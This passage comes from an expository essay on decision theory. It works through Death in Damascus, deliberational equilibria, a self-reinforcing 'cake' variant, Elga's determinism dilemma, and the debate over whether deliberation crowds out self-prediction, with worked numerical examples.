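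A larger c means smaller steps. Take c = 10 and let the traveller start undecided, at a = 0.5. Aleppo scores 6.5, Damascus 3.5, and the average is 5. Aleppo's excess is 1.5 and Damascus's is 0, so

new a = (10 × 0.5 + 1.5) / (10 + 1.5) = 6.5 / 11.5 ≈ 0.565.

Her credence that Death is in Aleppo rises from 0.35 to about 0.383. Aleppo now scores 6.17 and Damascus 3.83, so she raises a again, by a smaller amount, to about 0.605. The steps keep shrinking and a approaches 0.8. It also approaches 0.8 if she starts out certain of Aleppo, in which case her first step lowers it to 0.833. With a caution constant of 1, that first step would instead lower a from 1 to one-third, and she would then have to raise it again. Armendt notes that deliberation in discrete steps can swing back and forth like this, while continuous deliberation always settles down in this problem.

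The equilibrium is at a = 0.8, where Death is equally likely to be in either city. Both options then score 5, so nothing pushes her credence either way.

Arntzenius holds that a rational person is at equilibrium all along, and calls the step-by-step story a "crutch" for showing that an equilibrium exists. His reason is a principle he names after Edith Piaf, that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decision. He also treats acting with a credence of 0.8 that she will go to Aleppo as the same thing as making a mixed decision that gives Aleppo probability 0.8 and Damascus 0.2.

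Joyce argues that deliberation gives the traveller evidence about where Death is, and that she should use all of it before choosing if getting it has no downside. Her beliefs are also inconsistent until she reaches equilibrium. At a = 0.5, she thinks she is 50% likely to go to Damascus, which scores worse, although as a rational agent she should expect to take the better option. Once a reaches 0.8, the options are tied, and Joyce allows her to choose either.

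Armendt drops the requirement to reach equilibrium. On his view it is rational at any moment to take the option that scores best on one's current credences, so someone who runs out of time at a = 0.6 can rationally go to Aleppo. Few people could find the equilibrium of a messy real problem anyway. But someone who recognises the type of problem knows that deliberation would end in a tie, so she can skip it and "just pick".

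Ahmed objects that the equilibrium is a strange state of mind, because Paul would be 90% sure that he won't press while being indifferent between pressing and not pressing. Schwarz compares Paul with Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally good stacks of hay. The ass can resolve to eat the left one and be confident that it will, without preferring it. The comparison only partly works, because resolving on one option would end Paul's indifference but doesn't end the ass's. Schwarz also suggests that at equilibrium some process below the level of reasons selects the act, so the agent controls how undecided she is but not which act she finally performs.

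Khan examines whether evidentialists who deliberate would end up where causal decision theorists do. In her version, fleeing to Aleppo lowers the payoff by 1, and Death is 99% reliable in both cities. A causal decision theorist who deliberates should end up with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. Khan then applies Huttegger's model, in which an evidentialist's choice gives her less and less evidence about the world as she gets to know her own mind. Exactly how this evidence diminishes doesn't affect where deliberation ends in Newcomb's Problem, but it does in Death in Damascus. Khan concludes that Huttegger's reconciliation of the two theories doesn't carry over without further, questionable assumptions.

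### A score of 5 and a prospect worth 3.4

At equilibrium each city scores 5, as if the traveller had an even chance of surviving. She doesn't. These are her credences in the four possible combinations:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| She goes to Damascus | 0.02 | 0.18 |

She survives in the top right and bottom left cells, with a total probability of 0.34, so her prospects are worth 3.4. Calculating from the news values also gives 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. She would do better to go straight to Aleppo, which is worth 4.

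The missing 1.6 is due to the correlation between her choice and Death's location. Each column of the table adds up to 0.5, so if the two were independent, she would survive half the time. But she ends up where Death is more than half the time.

Plommer gives an everyday example of the same mistake. An animal shelter tosses a coin to decide whether to send you two cats or two dogs, which are brothers named Tom and Tim. A friend offers you a $100 bet on Tim's species. If Tom turns out to be a cat, you must bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, you must bet that Tim is a cat. Each bet is fair on its own. Averaging them suggests the whole arrangement is fair, but you are certain to lose.

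Plommer says that Skyrms and Arntzenius average in this way when they value a mixed decision. But if the predictor foresees the act itself, a decision to take A with probability p and B otherwise is worth p × V(A) + (1 − p) × V(B), not the average of U(A) and U(B). So the mixed decision at equilibrium isn't ratifiable either. A traveller who has decided to go to Aleppo with probability 0.8 has a decision worth 3.4, and would prefer to go to either city for certain, since each scores 5. Plommer proves that no mixed decision is ratifiable in a two-option problem where both pure options are unratifiable and the credences in the states given the acts stay fixed. In his version of the Psychopath Button, pressing with probability 1/22 is worth about −4.3, while not pressing is worth 0.

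This is a bigger problem for Arntzenius's theory than for Joyce's. Plommer tentatively accepts Joyce's argument that a rational agent's credences should end up at the equilibrium, and agrees that either pure option is then permissible. He rejects only Joyce's claim that the mixed decisions are permissible too.

Whether any of this is a Goodhart failure depends on the measure. The first is the average of the two scores, which is supposed to give the value of being undecided. For the traveller, this average is 1 + 13a − 10a², while her real prospects are worth 1 + 3a. The average is therefore too high by 10a(1 − a), which is zero when she is certain which city she will choose and largest when she is evenly split.

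| a | Average of the scores | Real prospects | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 5.225 | 2.95 | 2.275 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Someone who chose her self-prediction to maximise this average would settle on 0.65. She would think her situation worth 5.225 when it was worth 2.95, and would miss the 4 she could have had by making up her mind to go to Aleppo. This fits Goodhart's law well. In Newcomb's Problem the average and the real prospects agree at every credence, because the second door adds the same amount whatever is behind the first. The error appears only when a change in the self-prediction changes the value of one option relative to the other. It has the opposite sign when leaning towards an option counts in its favour, as it would if the traveller were hoping to find cake in the city someone had predicted she would visit.

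Skyrms's deliberator doesn't make that mistake, though. She continues past 0.65 to 0.8 even as the average falls, because she is comparing the options with each other rather than trying to raise the average. A causal decision theorist can also defend each score of 5 on its own. Given that Death is equally likely to be in either city and that nothing she does will move him, going to Aleppo gives her an even chance of avoiding him. On this view, 3.4 is a sound forecast of how she will fare but is irrelevant to which city she should choose.

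The forecast does matter if someone offers her a sure amount instead of facing the choice, as the contestant was offered a price for her place on the show. If she thinks facing the choice is worth 5, she will mistakenly turn down a sure 4.5.

Functional decision theorists think the scores are wrong even for choosing between the cities. They object that when the traveller imagines going to Damascus instead, she holds Death's forecast fixed, although she believes Death can predict the outcome of deliberation like hers. In Khan's version, Death is 99% reliable in both cities, so people who flee survive no more often than people who stay, yet the deliberating causal decision theorist pays to flee nearly half the time. She gives the same defence that Lewis gave for opening both doors. Death is already in one city or the other, and at equilibrium she thinks Damascus is more likely by just enough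 to make leaving worth the fare. Anyone who finds that defence unconvincing in Newcomb's Problem has little reason to accept it here.

### Leaving it to a coin

The traveller could do better if she had a coin whose toss Death couldn't predict. If she goes to Aleppo on heads and Damascus on tails, she survives half the time wherever Death is waiting, so the toss is worth 5. The coin closes the gap between score and prospects by removing the correlation that caused it. Since 5 is more than the 4 she could expect from choosing Aleppo herself, an evidentialist should want the coin too. William Harper argued in 1986 that in the original, symmetrical story, an even mixture of the two cities is ratifiable, although neither city is.

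The coin should be fair, not weighted 0.8 towards Aleppo to match the equilibrium. The 0.8 came from the 90% and the 60%, which describe how well Death foresees her ordinary choices and don't apply to a coin toss. If Death knew she was using a coin weighted towards Aleppo, he could wait there, and she would survive only 20% of the time.

Tossing a coin doesn't help if Death foresees how it will land. Plommer distinguishes predictors who foresee the act itself from those who foresee only the odds the agent has set. Plommer takes Death to be the first kind, because the moral of the story is that you can't cheat him. In a variant by the philosopher Paul Weirich, Death can tell when someone randomises and comes to find them wherever they are. Armendt, who describes this variant, finds such penalties for randomising rather artificial, but he also warns against "solving" a problem by adding an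 option that wasn't in it.

Being undecided does not make the traveller's choice random, as tossing a coin would. At equilibrium she has a credence of 0.8 that she will go to Aleppo, but Death may have foreseen whatever finally settles her choice. In Paul's case, if he let a coin decide, his pressing the button would no longer be evidence that he is a psychopath, because how the coin lands has nothing to do with his mental health. Plommer replies that this contradicts the set-up, in which Paul takes his pressing to be evidence of psychopathy however he comes to press.

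### Going through with it

Suppose the traveller has no coin. She reaches equilibrium, picks Aleppo, and starts preparing for the journey. Seeing herself do this, she becomes more than 80% confident that she is going to Aleppo, and Damascus now scores higher. Joyce permits her to pick either city, but that doesn't explain how she ever sets off for one.

Plommer sees two possibilities and is uneasy about both. The traveller's credences might stay at equilibrium until it is too late to turn back, but it is hard to believe that she would learn nothing from watching her own preparations. Or she might be resolute and ride on even though she has come to think Damascus the better choice, but then it is unclear why a rational person would do that. Armendt and Joyce are less troubled by the regret, since she would feel it in either city. Their point answers the charge that she has chosen badly, but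 it doesn't explain why she would ride on.

*The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* discusses the principle that, when comparing two options, you can ignore any possibility in which they are equally good, provided your choice doesn't affect whether it obtains. If two routes are equally good on a dry day, for instance, you should choose between them as though it were going to rain. Causal decision theory satisfies this principle, and the paper argues that, given some minimal assumptions, the principle itself leads to instability. If that is right, a theory that avoids the difficulty by never changing its verdict as the traveller makes up her mind must reject either the principle or one of those assumptions.

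## Cake in Damascus, where expecting to choose an option recommends it

In a companion to his version of Death in Damascus, Gallow replaces Death with the traveller's fairy godmother, who has left a cake in whichever city she predicted the traveller would visit. The godmother is as reliable as Death was, so the traveller finds the cake with probability 90% if she goes to Damascus and 60% if she goes to Aleppo. Finding the cake is worth 10 and missing it is worth 0.

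Let a again be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Her credence that the cake is in Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.5a, the same formula as for Death, but now she wants to be where the prediction was. So

U(Aleppo) = 10 × (0.1 + 0.5a) = 1 + 5a
U(Damascus) = 10 × (0.9 − 0.5a) = 9 − 5a.

| Credence that she will go to Aleppo (a) | P(cake in Aleppo) | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 9 |
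| 0.5 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 6 | 4 |

The scores cross at 0.8 again, but in the opposite direction. The more confident she becomes that she will take an option, the better it scores against the other, so the choice is self-reinforcing. A causal decision theorist who starts at a = 0.9 should go to Aleppo, which scores 5.5 against 4.5 for Damascus. Yet people who go to Aleppo find cake six times in ten, and people who go to Damascus find it nine times in ten. The news values are therefore 6 for Aleppo and 9 for Damascus, so an evidential decision theorist goes to Damascus whatever she expected to do.

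### A verdict that confirms itself

When Death was waiting, each decision undermined itself, so the traveller could tell that something was wrong. She gets no such warning here. As she packs for Aleppo, *a* rises towards 1 and Aleppo's lead grows from 1 to 2. If she had packed for Damascus instead, she would have ended up preferring Damascus by 9 to 1. Ratifiability, which ruled out both cities in the earlier story, can't help her choose here because both cities are ratifiable.

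More deliberation doesn't help. With Skyrms's Nash map and a caution constant of 10, a traveller who starts at 0.7 moves to about 0.654 and continues down to 0, while one who starts at 0.9 moves to about 0.901 and rises slowly to 1. A traveller who starts at exactly 0.8 stays there, but the slightest shift either way would send her toward 0 or 1.

Suppose two sisters get the same letter from their godmother and like cake equally. One is 90% confident she will go to Aleppo, and the other is 50% confident. According to causal decision theory, the first should go to Aleppo and the second to Damascus. Each will approve of her choice afterwards, and the first will never learn from her scores that she could have done better. This makes the case harder for the theory than Newcomb's Problem, where a contestant who opens both doors can say that she gained $10,000 whatever was behind door 1. Here,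 which city is better depends on where the cake is. The critic also doesn't need to appeal to news value, because causal decision theory itself favours Damascus for anyone who expects to go there.

Goodhart's law fits this case imperfectly. A traveller certain of going to Aleppo gives it a score of 6, which is how well people who go there do, so she hasn't inflated anything. At a = 0.9, both scores are too low as forecasts: 5.5 for Aleppo, which is worth 6 to those who visit it, and 4.5 for Damascus, which is worth 9. She is misled because expecting to choose Aleppo lowers the score she gives Damascus. The average of the two scores, weighted by her probabilities, is 9 − 13a + 10a², while her real prospects are worth 9 − 3a, so the average is too low by 10a(1 − a). With Death in place of the cake, it was too high by the same amount.

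### Hare and Hedden on what a person subjectively ought to do

The labels "self-reinforcing" and "self-frustrating" come from the title of Hare and Hedden's paper, which is about what a person "subjectively ought" to do. That depends on what she believes, not on how things really are. In their example, a hungry guest at a party wants to please her host. The hors d'oeuvres look delicious, and she doesn't know that they carry a lethal strain of botulism. She subjectively ought to eat them, though doing so will be disastrous.

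Any theory of this kind lets a person's false beliefs affect what she ought to do. The dispute is about whether her beliefs about her own upcoming choice should affect it too. Gallow credits Hare and Hedden with independent arguments against this feature of causal decision theory, though he doesn't endorse them. The guest and the traveller clearly differ in at least one way, since deciding to eat gives the guest no new evidence about the food, whereas deciding to go to Damascus would give the traveller evidence that the cake is there.

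One of their cases, the Nice Demon, goes back to Skyrms in 1982. In the version in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986), A yields 1 and B yields 2 if the demon predicted that choice, and a choice he didn't predict yields nothing. If the demon is always right and b is your credence that you will choose B, A scores 1 − b and B scores 2b. If you go by your current scores, you should choose A whenever b is less than one-third. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* simply calls B the rational choice, and treats such cases as a sign that maximizing expected utility must be supplemented with other principles.

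A choice can reinforce itself without a predictor. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* describes someone choosing which of two embryos to fertilise, on the assumption that only the well-being of actual people counts. Whichever embryo she chooses will develop into a person with a life worth living. If she chooses the left-hand one, that person's good life counts and the other, merely possible life doesn't, so she did better to choose the left. Likewise, if she chooses the right-hand one, she did better to choose that. Suppose the left-hand embryo's life would be worth 8 and the right-hand one's 5. If she is certain she will choose the right-hand embryo, she compares 5 with 0, because she leaves out the better life. Her prediction changes whose interests count, rather than giving her evidence about something already settled.

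### Changing your mind in two steps

Gallow argues that causal decision theory conflicts with a plausible principle about doing one thing and then another. Suppose the traveller is at a = 0.9.

1. She can raise her credence that she will go to Damascus, by forming the intention to go there.
2. It is permissible for her to raise it. Only epistemic norms govern credences, and her intention would be good evidence that she will go.
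3. Once that credence is above 0.2, causal decision theory permits her to go to Damascus.
4. If you can now do one thing, are permitted to do it, and will then be permitted to do another, you are now permitted to do the first and then the second.

It follows that she is now permitted to form the intention and then go to Damascus. But as long as a is above 0.8, causal decision theory forbids her to go there. Gallow concludes that causal decision theorists have to deny the principle in the fourth step.

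She can very probably form the intention, since she only has to raise her credence that she will go to Damascus from 0.1 to a little over 0.2. She now thinks going there is worse, and one might doubt that a person can sincerely intend to do what she thinks is worse. But she knows she would stop thinking so once she intended to go, so the intention would last, unlike an intention to flee from Death.

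The permission is more doubtful. Gallow's reason for it concerns credences, but the traveller forms an intention, which a decision theory can assess like any other act. Suppose that forming the intention will take her to Damascus. Her current credence that the cake is there is 0.45, so the intention scores 4.5, against 5.5 for leaving her plans alone. Causal decision theory then forbids her to form the intention, so the case never tests the principle about sequences. This seems to be the causal decision theorist's best reply, but it requires the traveller to turn down an intention that she knows she would strongly endorse as soon as she had it. The reply is also harder to make for someone who agrees with Joyce that deliberators may set their act credences freely, since on his view the traveller could lower a without intending anything first.

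The third step works only if the godmother foresaw that people might form intentions in order to change the scores. If her 90% and 60% describe only people who follow their first inclinations, such an intention gives the traveller no evidence about the cake, and Damascus would still score 4.5 when she set off. Gallow gives the percentages without this exception, so the step holds in his story, but it would often fail with a less reliable predictor.

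The principle is too strong as it stands. Suppose a walker expects sunshine, but it is raining. She may look out of the window, and once she sees the rain, she may take her umbrella. But it doesn't follow that she may now resolve to look and then take it, since for all she knows the sky is clear. The principle needs a proviso that the agent won't learn anything unexpected along the way. This proviso doesn't rescue causal decision theory, because the traveller knows beforehand exactly what she would learn from her intention.

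Even with the proviso, causal decision theorists have to reject the principle in some cases that have nothing to do with forming intentions. In one such case, a corridor forks, and 90% of the people who go left carry a certain harmless gene, compared with 10% of those who go right. A woman thinks it 25% likely that she will go left, so her credence that she has the gene is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. She can also bet $10 at even odds that she has it.

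If she has to choose her route and decide about the bet together, the bet's expected value on her present credences is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −$4, and she shouldn't make it whichever way she goes. If she goes left first and decides about the bet afterwards, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = $8, and she should make it. She could have foreseen this. The later verdict looks right because people who go left and bet usually win, and this counts in favour of Gallow's principle.

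Gallow's other work gives causal decision theorists a possible reply, though. *Escaping the Cycle* presents a decision in which they seem to evaluate a plan differently depending on whether the agent chooses it all at once or in stages. Gallow shows that this would leave them open to exploitation and poor in the long run. But he thinks the trouble comes from a mistaken idea of when one decision counts as part of a larger one. If he is right, a conflict between a single choice and a sequence of choices isn't always enough to refute the theory.

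### What a starting credence is evidence of

A traveller who is 90% confident that she will go to Aleppo may have learned something about what her godmother expected. Her godmother knows her well, and whatever makes the traveller expect to go to Aleppo may have led her godmother to expect it too. If so, the traveller should use that information when deciding where to go.

In an example from Fusco, the starting credence comes from habit. You live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and your friend Dolly, an extremely accurate predictor, helps with the rent by leaving $10 a month for you at the local Dunkin' Donuts. You have collected it there for years, so you are 75% confident that you will go there again today. You then learn the rule Dolly has always followed. If she predicts that you will go to Hoboken, she leaves $10 there, and if she predicts that you will take the free bus to Secaucus, she leaves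 $15 there instead. If you treat Dolly as certain to be right, Hoboken scores 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and Secaucus scores 0.25 × 15 = 3.75.

It would be odd to ignore years of envelopes in Hoboken. But Fusco points out that Dolly also predicts whether you will discover her rule. You formed your habit before you knew about the $15, so it may be a poor guide to what she expected you to do once you knew.

How far this defence goes depends on whether the traveller's choice would still be evidence about where the cake is once she has taken her starting credence into account. If it wouldn't, the cake is in Aleppo with probability 0.55 whichever way she goes, and only 45% of the people who start where she did and go to Damascus find it. Aleppo is then the better choice for her, and evidential decision theory also recommends it. But her scores would no longer change as she makes up her mind, so the choice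 wouldn't be self-reinforcing. This is the tickle defence again, used here by causal decision theorists. If people who start at 0.9 and go to Damascus still find cake nine times in ten, as in the story, then the choice provides much evidence that the starting credence doesn't.

Gallow objects, as he did to the tickle defence, that the traveller may be unable to introspect her own credences. He adds that she may not be a causal decision theorist. If she follows evidential decision theory, she will go to Damascus however confident she was at first that she would go to Aleppo, so her initial credence is no evidence about her choice or about the cake. Yet if that credence was above 0.8, her choice is irrational according to causal decision theory.

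This second objection is probably weaker than it looks. An evidentialist who knows how she makes decisions would expect to go to Damascus, so a would be close to 0. If she starts at 0.9, she is badly wrong about herself, and her credence about the cake is therefore wrong too. She is then like the guest with the hors d'oeuvres, who subjectively ought to act on a mistaken belief. It isn't obvious that a theory of the subjective ought should treat her differently.

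Causal decision theorists can also defend the verdict without treating the starting credence as a special clue. To be coherent, someone who is 90% confident of going to Aleppo has to be 55% confident that the cake is there. Her choice won't move the cake. A friend who had seen it would want her to go wherever it was, and by her own credences that is more likely to be Aleppo. If she goes to Damascus because going would make her confident of finding cake there, she is mistaking control over her credence for control over the cake's location. Gallow himself warns against that mistake in discussing the two boxes with equal contents.

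The 55% is a problem because her only reason for thinking that the friend would probably send her to Aleppo is that she will probably go there, and she is still deciding whether to go. This didn't matter in the case of the two boxes, because the friend had no preference between them at any credence. Here her estimate of what the friend wants depends on what she expects to do.

### Betting on the laws of nature

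Fusco uses decision dependence to defend causal decision theory against a dilemma about physics. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) sets out the dilemma, building on earlier cases by Ahmed. Let D be a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, such as Newtonian mechanics. If D is true, the laws and the complete state of the world at any one time fix everything else that happens. Your credence in D is above one-half.

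In one problem, you raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and you care only about being right. It seems obvious that you should raise it. The other problem concerns H, the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You get M if H is true, and a small extra benefit, T, if you keep your hand down. You can't affect the state of the world in 1900, and keeping your hand down is better by T whether or not H is true. This has the structure of Newcomb's Problem, so a causal decision theorist should keep her hand down.

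Elga proves that a very wide class of theories can't give both answers. These theories score an option by supposing that you take it and averaging the values of the possibilities, weighted by your credences under that supposition. Evidential decision theory and the familiar versions of causal decision theory all work this way. They differ only in how they carry out the supposing. Whatever the method, call the resulting credences:

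| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | p | q | 0 | r |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | x | y | z |

The two zeros are there because H and D together entail that you raise your hand, while D without H entails that you don't. In the first problem, raising your hand wins if D is true (credence p) and keeping it down wins if D is false (credence x + z), so raising it is better only if x + z is less than p.

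In the second problem, raising your hand scores M(p + q) and keeping it down scores Mx + T. Keeping it down has to score higher however small T is compared with M, so p + q is at most x, and p is at most x − q. Together, the two results imply that x + z is less than x − q, so z + q is less than zero, which is impossible because credences can't be negative.

The proof uses the same credences for both problems, although you care about different things in each. Elga notes that you must therefore be ignorant of or mistaken about your own values in at least one of them. He suggests that rationality might still require you to maximize expected utility, or that one could define the credences over possibilities that leave out your values.

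Fusco disputes the assumption that you have the same credences in both problems. You may begin with the same credences, but the prizes give you reasons to act differently, and your credences change as you decide. In the first problem you become confident that you will raise your hand, and so more confident in H. In the second you become confident that you will keep it down, and so less confident in H. By the time you act, your credences in the two problems differ, so the proof no longer applies. The dependence on self-predictions, which looked like a defect in the cake case, allows the theory to give both of the answers Elga wanted.

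Fusco illustrates this by adding a second benefactor in New Jersey, who put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay in Hoboken and left $5 for you in Secaucus in any case. As in Newcomb's Problem, one option is better whatever was predicted, since going to Secaucus always gets you $5 more. If you start out 75% confident of Hoboken and use Skyrms's method, Dolly's offer alone leads you to Hoboken and the second offer alone leads you to Secaucus. When you arrive in Secaucus, you are sure that your benefactor predicted it, and those credences would make Hoboken the wrong choice in Dolly's problem. So the same starting credences can lead to both choices, even though the credences you end with in the second problem don't support your choice in the first. The parallel with Elga's proof isn't exact, because here the starting credences already favour both choices, and Elga shows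 that no single set of credences could do that in his problems.

If Elga insists that you face both problems at once, the payoffs add up and you have a new problem. If both benefactors predicted Hoboken, you get $30 by staying and $25 by leaving. If both predicted Secaucus, you get nothing by staying and $20 by leaving. At 75% confidence in Hoboken, staying scores 22.5 and leaving scores 23.75. Leaving no longer pays more under both predictions, so a causal decision theorist who opens both doors in Newcomb's Problem isn't thereby obliged to leave. Fusco argues that the same is true of Elga's two problems combined, unless T is greater than the stake on D.

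This reply is incomplete. Suppose your credence in D is 0.9 and you are nearly certain that you will raise your hand to endorse it. To evaluate keeping your hand down, you have to suppose something that H and D rule out. If you hold the past fixed, you must suppose that D is false, and then betting against D looks like a sure win. To get the right answer, you need to hold the laws fixed. But in the second problem, where you expect to keep your hand down, holding the laws fixed gives the wrong answer, and you need to hold the past fixed instead. If you suppose that you raise your hand and D is still true, then H is also true, so raising your hand seems to get you the large prize.

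Fusco discusses a related question from the philosopher Cian Dorr, who asks whether the past or the laws would have been different if he had blinked. She answers that her approach isn't committed to either claim. Even if so, she still needs a score for the option you don't take, and changing the credences doesn't provide one.

Other defenders of causal decision theory start from this difficulty. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, on the standard account of such suppositions, any change in your present choice requires either a broken law or a different past. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* proposes either adding impossible worlds to that account or redescribing the problem using rigid designators, terms that pick out the same thing in every possible situation. Joyce thinks that if D is true, you don't face a real decision, because one of your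 options is impossible, so you should consider only what happens if D is false.

Fusco is also more permissive than Skyrms in a way that bears on the cake, since she allows you to choose any ratifiable option. In Dolly's problem, the average score at 75% confidence in Hoboken is about 6.56. As her confidence shifts toward Secaucus, the average falls to 6 before rising to 15. Skyrms's deliberator never begins that shift, because Secaucus scores below the average at the start, so she settles for $10. Fusco would let her move toward Secaucus even though the average falls at first.

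A traveller who starts at a = 0.9 may then go straight to Damascus, and Gallow's argument about the two steps no longer shows that the theory contradicts itself. But Aleppo is ratifiable too, and Fusco's view permits Damascus without requiring it. On this view, a traveller who goes to Aleppo because she always expected to has still done nothing wrong.

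## Whether you can bet on your own choice while making it

Every calculation so far has used a credence about what the agent will choose: t for the walker with the umbrella, b for the contestant, and a for the traveller. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that a person should have no such credence while she is deciding. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, no sound measure of an option's value can depend on the agent's prediction of her own choice, and the problems in the Damascus case came from including that prediction in the calculations.

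Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak form of this thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that someone who is choosing can't give any of her options a credence of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she can't give them credences at all. Even if the strong thesis is true, other people can predict her, she can predict what she will choose next week, and she can have credences conditional on her options, such as a credence of 0.8 in rain given that she takes the umbrella.

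But the walker's credence in rain was 0.3 + 0.5t, so if that credence is 0.5, t has to be 0.4. If the strong thesis rules out her having a credence t, it also rules out her having a credence in rain, and then the causal utility of leaving the umbrella, 10 × (1 − P(rain)), is undefined. The news values of 7 and 5 are still defined, provided we treat conditional credences as basic and don't define them by dividing by P(A). So the strong thesis would leave causal decision theorists with no score at all in the cases where causal utility had been unstable.

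### What the price of a bet reveals

The main argument for the strong thesis is about betting. A traditional way to measure someone's credence is to find the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. If that price is 90 for a bet that pays 200, her betting rate is 90/200, and her credence is 0.45. With small sums, this rate should stay the same when the prize changes, so her price for a bet that pays 100 should be 45.

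Suppose you are choosing between A, which is worth 5 to you, and B, which is worth 8. Someone offers you a bet that pays 10 if you choose A, at a price of c. You now have four combinations to choose from:

| | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet | 15 − c | 8 − c |
| Decline the bet | 5 | 8 |

As long as c is below 7, the best combination is to buy the bet and choose A. So you should pay up to 7, which looks like a credence of 0.7 that you will choose A. Yet without the bet you would have chosen B. The 7 is just the prize of 10 minus the 3 you lose by switching from B to A, and how likely you thought you were to choose A doesn't come into it. Changing the prize changes the supposed credence:

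| Prize if you choose A | Highest price worth paying | Price ÷ prize |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 97 | 0.97 |

Spohn pointed out in 1977 that whether you accept a bet on your own act depends only on what you stand to gain. Rabinowicz compares two bets that you will do A, one that costs 10 and pays 15, and one that costs 4 and pays 6. The ratio of stake to prize is the same, but if you do A, you gain 5 from the first bet and only 2 from the second. If A is otherwise worse than B by 3, you should take the first bet and refuse the second.

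You were going to choose B anyway, so you lose nothing by paying up to 10 for a bet that pays 10 if you choose B. Your betting rate for B is therefore 1. Your rates for A and B then add up to 0.7 + 1 = 1.7, although you can choose only one of them.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, builds his argument on bets like the one on B. If credences are betting rates, you are certain you will choose B. By the weak thesis, an option you are certain you won't choose isn't available to you, so A isn't available. The same happens in every choice, so only the best options are ever available. A rule to choose the best option would then never rule anything out. Levi thinks a theory of rational choice has to rule something out at least some of the time, so he gives up the act credences.

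He doesn't say that having them is contradictory. An agent could have credences about her choice and never use them to calculate expected values, but he thinks these would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

### Whether betting rates are credences

Rabinowicz finds a gap in Spohn's argument. Paying nearly 7 for the bet on A makes sense only if you are sure that you will then choose A. Suppose the price is 5 and you think it 60% likely that you will choose A once you have bought the bet. Buying is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, which is less than the 8 you can get without it. If you have no such doubts because you are certain that you always choose the best option, then you are also certain that you won't choose A when no bet is on offer, which is inconsistent with the weak thesis.

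The argument does not need this certainty. You might think you are unlikely to choose A when no bet is on offer, but likely to choose it once someone offers you a generous bet that you will. The offer then changes the credence it was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz accepts this and agrees that a deliberator has no betting rates for her options. But he denies that this leaves her without credences about them, and concludes that credences and betting rates are less tightly connected than Spohn and Levi assume.

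Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, supports him with an example that has nothing to do with deliberation. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would still be awake at five in the morning, so his confidence would drop as soon as he had made the bet. It doesn't follow that he had no credence before the bet. This seems decisive against the simple form of the betting argument, because it shows that a bet can change an ordinary credence.

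Rabinowicz also worries that the argument would rule out credences about your later choices, which Levi wants to allow. A bet on what you will do next Tuesday gives you a reason to do it then. One reply is to imagine a bet that you forget as soon as you have made it. It can't influence you on Tuesday, so its price can reveal what you now expect. You have no time to forget a bet on a present choice, because you decide about the bet and the act together.

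Against Levi, he argues that an agent can be willing to buy the bet and choose B without being willing simply to buy the bet. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not simply to accelerate. Levi answers that buying the bet and choosing B is a single option under the agent's control, so she can't doubt that she will choose B once she has bought the bet. That is a fair account of his example, but it makes the price even less informative about belief. If you can make sure that a bet wins, the price you will pay reflects that power rather than how likely you thought you were to choose B before the offer.

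Rabinowicz describes one arrangement that could reveal an act credence. You agree to a price for a bet on A, and the other party then decides whether you are the buyer or the seller. Buying would give you a reason to choose A and selling would give you a reason not to, but if you have no idea which it will be, you have no new reason either way. Suppose your credence in A is 0.2 and the prize is 10. At a price of 3, buying is worth 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 and selling is worth 1. At a price of 1, buying is worth 1 and selling is worth −1. At a price of 2, both are worth 0. If you judge the agreement by the worse of the two roles, you will accept only a price of 2, which is your credence times the prize.

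He admits that people are rarely so completely ignorant of what the other party will do. The result also depends on the rule of judging by the worse role, and Levi's own rule for such situations would require you to refuse every price. The arrangement shows that an act credence could have some connection with betting, but it is not a practical way to measure one.

### Whether act credences would be of any use

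Spohn argues more simply that a decision maker "chooses the act he likes most", however probable it is. If the probability of an act plays no part in choosing it, there is no reason to include that probability in a model of choice.

Rabinowicz replies that if these credences do no harm, there is no reason to get rid of them. The agent may have had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today, and starting to deliberate doesn't discredit that evidence. The credences may even help her by letting her spend less time on an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to take. They also help explain why someone fleeing Death keeps changing her mind. Spohn told Rabinowicz that these last two points belong to a theory of how people deliberate, not to decision theory.

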